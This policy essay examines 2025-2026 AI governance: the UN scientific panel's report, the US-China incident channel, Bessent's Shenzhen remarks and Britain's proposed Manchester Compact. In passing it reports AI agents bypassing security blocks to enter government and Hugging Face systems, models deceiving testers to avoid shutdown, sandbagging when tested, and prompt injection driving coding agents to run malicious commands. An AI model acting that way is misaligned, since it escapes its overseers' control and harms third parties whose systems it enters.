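Framing may still have mattered earlier, when the hosts chose access and development as the subject. After that, a clause on runaway systems would have looked out of place, much as it would have in the 2024 UN resolutions, so no government had to argue against one. Comparing finished texts cannot show whether the hosts chose that subject because it would attract signatures or because they thought it mattered more. For India, both were probably true.

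### Two kinds of control at the Security Council

*UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes a Security Council debate on the same questions, held between the two summits on 24 September 2025 and chaired by South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung. Guterres told the Council that people "must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions" and asked for clear regulation of military AI, including legal reviews and safeguards against misuse. Pakistan's defence minister said that the conflict with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another. Lee, Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, and many other speakers wanted formal measures on military uses of AI.

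Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected every effort by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He rejected global governance again in New Delhi in February, but the United States still endorsed the summit's declaration.

Guterres wanted people to keep authority over machines, while Kratsios did not want international bodies to control governments and companies. The United States holds both positions. A month after the debate, its diplomats repeated the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. But together the two positions allow only a promise that each state keeps in its own way. Checking such a promise would require some of the international authority that Kratsios rejected.

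The General Assembly met the next day to open what it called a global dialogue on AI governance. Delegates discussed growth, medicine, energy, misinformation and human rights, and left military AI out.

### The bargain behind the panel

A month earlier, the Assembly had adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to carry out a promise in the Global Digital Compact. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They assess evidence, and their work must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Governments discuss what to do in the Dialogue, which meets in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body may deal with military AI.

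Guterres and the founders of OpenAI had called for a much stronger body, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argued that any such central body was premature because AI was changing too fast, no single institution would have the expertise, and overlapping networks of governments, companies and researchers would recover better if one of them failed. They also expected large groups to be limited by "narrower common ground" and allies to cooperate most deeply.

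The terms of resolution 79/325 look like a compromise on that narrow ground. Developing countries got a forum in which every state has a seat, which matters because, by a UN estimate, 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Governments that opposed global rules got two bodies with no power to make them. Military powers kept their armed forces outside its scope. The experts got control of their own text, whereas governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line.

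The United States still opposed the panel when the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay also against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel had no power to restrict anyone and had not yet written anything about AI, so the objection can only have been to the UN taking up the subject.

Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, defended the arrangement when they presented its first report on 1 July 2026. According to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript, he said that facts and preferences are different kinds of things and that mixing them distorts the facts. Ressa said that the report was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it made no prescriptions. An AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change without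 success, until many of its scientists began to tell governments what to do. Bengio replied that scientists remain free to campaign outside the panel, as both co-chairs do.

The reporter had a point, because evidence alone does not make a government act. But a panel that recommended limits on training AI would probably have lost members from the countries that train it. The actual panel includes two experts each from the United States and China and one from Russia. Its members did not have to endorse every sentence, but they broadly agreed on statements about control that their governments had just left out of a summit declaration. Agreement was easier because they had no government instructions and were promising nothing.

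### What the panel wrote about human control

The panel wrote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in about six weeks. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different fields had to agree on it.

In the executive summary, the panel wrote that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". It added that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of agents disobeying instructions is accumulating. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and could then hide their capabilities.

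The panel listed loss of control first among the changes that come when AI systems act for themselves. It argued that the risk grows as people give these systems more agency, and that current oversight is not good enough to catch a system that only pretends to share its makers' goals. It thought the risk could rise further if AI speeds up AI research. These passages describe AI as an agent more fully than any text governments have negotiated since Seoul.

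The panel's findings on ordinary oversight may prove more useful to negotiators. Governments have put "human oversight" into many texts, but the panel found that nobody has made it a measurable requirement, with clear expectations for "intervention, reversibility and accountability". Adding a human reviewer, even at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome.

Suppose a ministry uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. An official who clicks "approve" 400 times a day would satisfy a rule that a person must oversee payments. A measurable rule might require that the official can stop the agent within a minute, that the ministry can recover any payment within a week, and that a named person answers for mistakes, all of which an auditor could check. The panel suggested using people where uncertainty is high, where context or ethical judgment matters, and where nobody can yet check the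 result automatically.

Elsewhere the panel used "control" in other senses. It called the most capable open models "difficult to control" because developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. It also said that countries relying on foreign models may lose "practical control" over the standards and safeguards built into them. A delegate from a country that builds no advanced AI may well find this last loss of control the most urgent, since it has already happened. Chin and colleagues' point that control always belongs to somebody in particular applies to the whole report.

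One of the panel's findings requires describing AI as both a tool and an agent. Attackers hid instructions in documents and code that AI coding agents would read, and got widely used agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts. The attackers misused the agents, which then acted against their own users. A rule against hacking would cover the attacker and a rule about secure design would cover the developer, so a state that committed to only one would address only part of the problem.

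The panel also found that safety assurance depends largely on the goodwill of developers, who design most of the tests and choose what to show government experts. It contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors examine. A government could therefore sincerely promise that AI developed on its territory will stay under human control and have no way to verify that it was keeping the promise.

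### The Geneva dialogue

Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the report came out. More than 30 members of the panel were due to attend. Guterres had summed up his message to governments as "do not wait", and Ressa had told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva".

The Assembly had asked governments only to exchange views at the meeting and the co-chairs to write a summary. Attempts to agree on "common understandings" were to wait for the second session, in 2027. Delegates could therefore discuss the panel's findings on control, but they had no text in which to make commitments about it. Bengio told UN News (2026) that the world lacks the right governance tools, both national and international. A Tech Policy Press commentary published the following week argued in its headline that the internet once had a "North Star" and that the Dialogue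 had made clear AI has none.

A modest agreement may be possible in 2027. For a student research project, *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts and found that cooperation looked most feasible on training and expertise for poorer countries, reporting AI incidents, and a shared vocabulary for risks. None of these requires a state to reveal sensitive details. The same experts ranked military use as the most severe risk, but the resolution excludes it from the Dialogue.

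### Who disappears when "humans" do not control AI

In a letter accompanying the report, the two co-chairs wrote that humans "do not control these systems". A United Nations press release calls the letter a "personal message". The phrase does not come from the panel's findings, but critics have read it together with the rest of the report.

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) starts with definitions of AI. The OECD dropped "human-defined objectives" from its definition in 2023. The EU's AI Act still describes systems as "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which implies a designer. The UN panel described AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and did not mention objectives or where they come from. Salvaggio calls the result "the system from nowhere", a product that seems to have no maker.

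The panel's accounts of harm also treat AI systems as the ones acting. It wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Salvaggio replies that companies strengthened this tendency by training models on human feedback, and that executives then released the models because their business depends on keeping users engaged. The panel also described models as lying to avoid being shut down, which Salvaggio blames on developers whose prompts did not rule out lying as a way to reach the goal. Margaryan made a similar objection to the word "agent", but Salvaggio adds that such language serves the industry, because warning that a product is terrifyingly powerful also advertises it. Salvaggio suggests following the example of climate science, in which the IPCC consistently states that people cause global warming.

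Salvaggio is right that "Chatbots have developed sycophancy" hides a decision, and a regulator who read only that sentence would not know who was responsible. But Salvaggio overstates how far people are missing from the panel's account. The panel wrote that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", which produced 91 percent of the notable models of 2025. It described AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable". In their letter, as quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the co-chairs blame "a handful of companies and a handful of governments" for making the most consequential decisions about humanity's future.

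Salvaggio also relies on a sentence from the panel's section on democracy, "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions", and wants it applied to AI generally. In context, the sentence is about persuasion. The panel was arguing that regulators should look at how platforms target and amplify content instead of policing individual posts. It is a good principle for flattery and discrimination, where companies can see the harm and choose to accept it. It less obviously covers a system that does something its makers tried to prevent.

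The best reply to Salvaggio is that people can be responsible for things they do not control. If a car's brakes fail, the driver does not control the car, but a court will still ask who made the brakes and who skipped the service. In many countries the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper was not careless. Saying that a company does not control its product is therefore an accusation against the company. Bengio made the underlying point at the launch, two weeks before Salvaggio's essay, when he said that the technology "is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives" and that people can change the rules.

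The reply also makes a factual point. Describing the break-in by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems as simply a design decision would suggest that better intentions at OpenAI would have prevented it. If the panel is right that reliable methods of control do not exist yet, a company with excellent intentions could still fail to control its agents.

A legal worry remains after this reply. Courts often excuse harm that nobody could have foreseen, and a company's lawyers might quote the UN to argue that nobody controls AI. But a warning that has gone to every government makes the failure foreseeable. When Guterres presented the report, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know." A developer who releases an agent after July 2026 will have trouble arguing that its disobedience was unforeseeable. Describing AI as an agent could therefore strengthen the case against the developer, provided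 the law names the developer as responsible.

### Two drafts of the same promise

The two ways of writing lead to different promises, as two of the report's own cases show.

| Case | What Salvaggio's wording suggests | What the panel's wording suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot agrees with a user's paranoid ideas | States forbid companies to reward a model for engagement at the expense of accuracy | States require stricter testing of long conversations and give companies legal incentives to build safer systems |
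| A model deceives its testers to avoid being shut down | States set rules for how developers train and prompt their models | States pay for research on control, require independent tests and monitor models after release |

Salvaggio's account of the chatbot is better because it identifies what the company should change, and a regulator with access to the training records could check it. The panel's account is only slightly weaker, since it also ends with duties on companies.

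The panel's wording deals better with the deceptive model. Rules on training help only if somebody knows which training produces an honest model, and nobody is sure. Independent tests would at least show when a method had failed, though a model that recognises a test might pass it dishonestly. The panel's wording also gives governments more reason to work together, because an agent can break into computers in any country, while a company's unfair chatbot is mostly a matter for local law.

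A drafter could combine them: "States shall require any company that releases an AI agent to show independent testers that a named person can stop it, and to pay for the harm if nobody can." This rule treats the machine as something that may act against its makers' wishes and puts the whole duty on people, as the European treaty of 2024 does. Each state would apply the rule through its own law, without a global regulator. However, testers would need access to the companies' best models, and companies now decide how much access to give.

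## The United States, China and Britain's proposal, 2026

The UN panel's July 2026 warning about control came between two incidents that illustrated it. In June an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian health data in an internal exercise when a security system blocked it. According to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a feature by China's state broadcaster CCTV News, the agent found another way into a government data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI said the model had entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service, but reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. In July other OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the incident that Bengio cited.

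In October, Anthropic reported similar findings about its own models in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

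Some people who had worked on safety at these companies were leaving. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

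In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in criminal attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre said the techniques were familiar but faster, cheaper and more persistent.

The cyberattacks are ordinary misuse, because someone chose the victim. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fit the agent framing better. Nobody at either company wanted a break-in or a false police tip, and in most cases the system got around something that should have stopped it. The departing staff combined the two framings. The fear of extinction is mostly about systems that act against everyone's wishes, but Coxon's complaint was about how the companies behaved.

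### Two accounts of one summit

Only part of this was public when Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. OpenAI apologised for the Australian intrusion three days after Xi left, and Anthropic's report came out two weeks after the visit.

The two governments published separate accounts of the summit. The White House released a fact sheet late on Friday night (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and China's summary followed on Saturday. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) had just described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. That description is still fair if "formal" means a text that both governments signed.

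| | White House fact sheet | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
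| Agreement on the term | Both leaders chose "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The American column comes from the fact sheet, as reported by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* and by Berkowitz. The Chinese column comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The accounts match on almost everything either government would have to do, but differ on what to call it.

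On 29 September Trump signed an order making "super intelligence" the US government's official term, CCTV News reported. Trump said that "artificial" means fake, as with the news media, whereas this technology is real. Beijing did not adopt the term. The Chinese foreign ministry said that at the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" and Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi may have agreed to the term in private and Chinese officials ignored it, or the White House may have mistaken politeness for agreement.

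Among researchers, "superintelligence" usually means a system that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, and the word belongs to the most alarming version of the agent framing. Trump's stated reason for choosing it was unrelated to this meaning. An "SI incident" could be any accident with a chatbot if SI is only a new name for AI, but if SI has the researchers' meaning, there might be nothing to report through the channel for years.

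The two governments gave the same arrangement different labels, one dramatic and one plain, but the obligations were the same. The comparison helps in judging how much words matter, though a label is only part of a framing, and neither government said in its account whether the danger comes from people or from machines.

### A channel without rules

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the talks for the United States, said that either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. Neither government has said publicly what counts as serious, who would receive the warning, or what must happen next. Stan reported that at the talks before the summit, the Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. That would have set a rough threshold, but the fact sheet does not define an incident.

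One explanation is lack of time. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations told 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state-media commentary, that the schedule had been very tight and that the two sides would take up specific problems in November. The commentary lists what they would need to settle:

- what counts as a major risk, and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control;
- which events a government must report, and how quickly;
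- what information it must share;
- what happens to a government that fails to report.

This is a good list, and the last item goes well beyond anything the two governments have announced. They probably had reasons besides lack of time for leaving all of it open, because each item would require one side to give up something it could keep under a bare promise to notify.

If a government had to report any model that copies itself onto computers outside its developer's control, its rival would learn from each report that a laboratory has a model capable of this, and roughly how well the laboratory guards its systems. The best-known incidents of 2026 all involved American companies, so under a strict reporting threshold Washington would have filed most of the reports. That may be why a Chinese commentator wanted penalties for failing to report, although the Americans proposed the alerts.

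The staffing of the US-China dialogue on AI raises the question of who is in charge. China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Officials had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024, outside those consultations. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Trade officials can negotiate agreements, but responding to an urgent alert at any hour requires someone who can read a server log and reach military commanders.

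It is unclear whether the channel is running yet. According to CCTV News, Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, a US think tank, understood by early October that it already was. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it.

The two militaries, by contrast, already had a working group on crisis communications. At the Washington summit they agreed to sign a memorandum on the subject, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The group held its fourth meeting on 2 and 3 November, according to China's defence ministry in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

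### Whether anyone would believe the call

American commentators compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which was a telegraph link. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the memorandum for it in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow their communications were, and it went into service that August. In that crisis each side knew whose missiles they were, but the victim of an AI incident may not know whether it was an accident, a crime or an attack by the rival state.

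Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one might misread a technical event as an attack.

An alert is useful because it lets a government say that a system on its territory did something nobody ordered. Describing AI as an agent makes that explanation possible, but it also lets governments use the explanation as a lie. A government whose spies have been caught in a rival's power grid could claim that an agent escaped from a laboratory.

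How much China can trust an alert depends on how often Washington lies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China traces 100 serious intrusions to computers in the United States, 10 caused by runaway agents and 90 by American spies. Washington reports all 10 accidents honestly. If it also passes off 30 of the deliberate intrusions as accidents, China receives 40 alerts, and each has only a 25 percent chance of being true. If Washington lies about just one, 10 of 11 alerts are true, or about 91 percent.

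The channel's value therefore depends on evidence, such as the agent's logs, that would let one government check the other's account. But those logs would also reveal how the model works and what tools it had, information neither government wants to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warned that distrust could slow even those.

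The other weakness is that incidents happen at companies. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian system in June, OpenAI discovered this in August, and it told Australia on 10 September. A hotline between two governments would not have sped up any of those steps, because Washington could have passed on a warning only after OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and reported it. A promise to notify a rival is therefore of little use without a domestic law that makes companies notify their own government.

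### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions "that SI makes", and added that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he used a third wording, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, covers the interview.

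The nearest precedent is the statement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima two years earlier.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions", or "major" actions and operations |
| What people keep | Control | Involvement |
| Who acts in the sentence | The two leaders, who affirm the need to keep control | SI, which "makes" decisions |
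| Where it is written | The same words in both governments' readouts | A television interview with an American minister |

Shenzhen covers far more decisions than Lima, since few military decisions concern nuclear weapons, but it is weaker on every other row. Someone "involved" in a decision may only have watched it happen, without the power to refuse it that control gives. Bessent's three versions also differ. Under the first, a human takes part in any decision the system makes, however small. The other two apply only to major actions, and Bessent did not say what makes an action major.

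The drone described earlier patrols for six hours and attacks any radar it recognises. Bessent's first version would require a person to take part each time it chose a radar. The third version would probably allow the whole flight, because destroying one radar would not be a major operation and a person launched the drone. An army could also send 1,000 such drones at once on one officer's order and still satisfy it, because a human being was involved in the launch.

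The wording of the two statements also falls on different sides of the tool and agent distinction. The Lima sentence did not mention AI, and a government could keep the promise by leaving the launch decision with its president. In Bessent's account of Shenzhen, the machine decides and acts, and people set limits on it. The administration, which has promoted a race for better AI, was describing AI as an agent. It apparently gave up nothing by doing so, since it kept the power to decide what "involved" and "major" mean.

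A case CNN reported in September shows what real human involvement can achieve. CCTV News, relaying the story, said US forces were preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said it carried nuclear material. An officer checked the report just beforehand and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The officer prevented a dangerous mistake by asking where the information came from, but Bessent's wording would not require that question. The error arose because the analyst had delegated part of the work to a system that got it wrong, not because anyone had misused the chatbot or lost control of it.

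### The Chinese readout and the missing dialogue

China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xi's wording is broader than Bessent's because it covers civilian AI, and stronger because it specifies control. But it is Xi's own appeal, much like the phrase in China's 2023 initiative, and Xinhua does not say that Trump accepted it.

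Leaving a topic out of a readout does not prove that the leaders disagreed about it, since China's first account of the Lima meeting also left out military AI. But both governments published the Lima promise. If a Chinese officer denied the Shenzhen understanding, the only evidence against the denial would be an American minister's word.

That week Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a written declaration that pledged talks on nuclear risk, EconoTimes reported, though it contained no new arms-control agreement.

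According to 凤凰网, Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks. As of 17 November, the two governments had still not announced a separate date for the dialogue. Neither the Chinese readout nor Reuters' account of Bessent's interview mentions a session. Perhaps the conversation in Shenzhen counted as the November exchange. If so, it produced no public answers to the questions that officials had postponed until then. The White House had slightly more room because it had said "by November" while China had said "in November", but the difference no longer mattered by the end of the month.

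### Chips, slowing down and each side's villain

On the Monday before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Bessent said the H200, which he called Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the best chip China could buy with a licence. He added that Chinese buyers had placed few orders while they tried to develop their own. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained.

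Neither Washington nor Beijing wanted to discuss limits on AI development. American AI companies had called for a slower pace, and the Trump administration refused. The Chinese foreign ministry also rejected the companies' appeal and warned against spreading panic, according to 观察者网's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), which relayed a report by Axios. The executives had also asked the two governments to coordinate on safety standards, and OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, had talked of a "red telephone". By the end of September, the governments had accepted only the last of these three requests, which required the least of them.

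According to the same report, Bessent expected the talks to cover both open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed ones. Open models divide the two countries because Chinese companies release many of the best ones. It is also hard for an incident channel to cover open models, because their developers cannot see what happens to the copies.

Each government says it fears AI out of control, and each also has a more familiar danger in mind:

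Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Earlier in the year the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent also said in the spring that there would probably be no talks on AI if China were ahead, and he planned to spread American AI practices and values to the world.

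In the Chinese account, the danger is an American monopoly on AI. At the White House in September, Xi asked that the two countries play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”*, 2026). In November, after Washington signed a supply-chain pact on AI with nine other countries, China's foreign ministry objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive circles (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

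Both accounts describe AI as a tool in the rival's hands. Xi also used both the tool and agent framings at the White House, asking for joint action against misuse and for people to keep control of the technology. The agent framing was the part Trump and Xi could share, but neither side withdrew its accusations about the other's use of AI as a tool.

### Why the agreement stopped where it did

Worry about misuse was enough to start the talks, although fear of incidents is the most obvious cause. Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and Rudd said that the two sides had agreed on a channel in principle that month. The OpenAI agents broke into Australian and Hugging Face systems afterwards, in June and July. In the spring, Bessent was worried by the arrival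 of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Because of these models' skills, the Treasury was helping the 11 largest US banks to patch weaknesses in their software.

The summer's incidents probably shaped what the talks produced. By September, May's vague plan for a dialogue had become a specific channel for incidents, at a time when the best-known AI accidents had no human attacker. Little else seems to explain why incidents were the one concrete item in both accounts, though Lehane's lobbying may have helped.

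Domestic politics explains the name and much of what the proposal omits. After the Washington summit Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". That language is meant for a domestic audience. The administration also hosted most of the country's technology executives for lunch at the White House on the day Trump signed the order on SI. Neither group objects to an understanding that binds no company and creates no institution. China's politics favour a different form, with the UN at the centre of AI governance. Its foreign ministry repeated this position on 28 September, while saying it would keep talking to Washington (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). But neither government has offered to let outsiders into its laboratories.

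Rivalry best explains why both sides accepted a duty to talk but no loss of position in the race. This fits the two-state game, in which fear of a shared disaster makes restraint possible only if each side also trusts the other. Bessent also separated the agreement from the race, saying that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

That leaves framing a small role, mostly in defining what the channel is for. Two governments could set up a line for reporting each other's hacking, but they would use it constantly and settle nothing. A line for accidents covers harm that a system may do against its own government's wishes, which rivals can discuss without accusing each other. So the agent framing seems to have made the channel easier to propose. A more cynical reading is that both leaders wanted something friendly to announce and an AI hotline required the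 least work. The November dialogue would have been a good test of this, because leaders who were serious about accidents would have used it to agree on a threshold.

### The Manchester Compact

In a speech on 30 November, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for good.

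Burnham's reason is the agent framing in its strongest form, since a system that is rewriting itself can be dangerous without anyone misusing it. A government that believed the tipping point was near would most directly respond by limiting the research that leads to it, but none of the four subjects does that. Burnham seems to have combined the strongest description of the danger with milder remedies, as the ministers in Seoul did in 2024, perhaps because limits on research would immediately lose the support of both the United States and China.

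Some of the four subjects would be harder to agree on than others. "Beneficial use" repeats the New Delhi language, which 90 countries accepted. Disclosure of incidents would extend the US-China channel to 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. It would matter most to places like Australia, which have no laboratories of their own to monitor but do have systems that an agent can enter. Human oversight is easy to endorse but hard to define, as the UN panel found. Independent checks would be the hardest, because they would require someone other than OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek to test those companies' models, and the Trump administration has opposed nearly every international body that might do so.

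| Text | Source of harm | What it restricts | Who owes the duty | Who refused | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Serious incidents, undefined | Secrecy about accidents | The two governments | Nobody | One side would find an incident the other had not reported |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | SI acting alone in major military actions | Delegation | Both armed forces, on Bessent's account | China's readout omits it | Perhaps after an attack, if at all |
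| Manchester Compact, proposed | AI that escapes human direction | Delegation and secrecy, with outside checks | Governments, which would have to bind companies | No text to refuse yet | Depends on who does the checking |

The early argument in Britain has been about whether to pass a domestic law or seek international agreement first. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this, because a British law would not reach a laboratory in California. However, Britain will be asking other governments to accept independent checks that it has not yet written into its own law, and it would negotiate from a stronger position if it could show that such checks work.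 Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, which might settle what Britain wants.

The forum is a harder problem. The G20 works by consensus, so Washington could block the Compact just as Russia blocked a treaty mandate on autonomous weapons. Stan reported that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Trump repeated in Shenzhen that the United States opposes global rules that could control or stifle AI. At least one G20 meeting in early September ended without an agreed communiqué, and Chinese state media said Beijing regretted this. China may like the Compact's central phrase, which is close to its own, but it has usually preferred the UN to forums where the richest democracies set the agenda.

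The United States is hosting a summit at Trump's golf resort near Miami in mid-December, before Britain's turn as host. Trump and Xi expect to meet there for the fourth time in 2026, and they still have to settle a tariff truce and cuts to import duties. The White House could use the meeting to put the Shenzhen understanding into a sentence that both governments publish. Bessent described his approach to the meeting and to relations with China generally as "a very realistic point of view".
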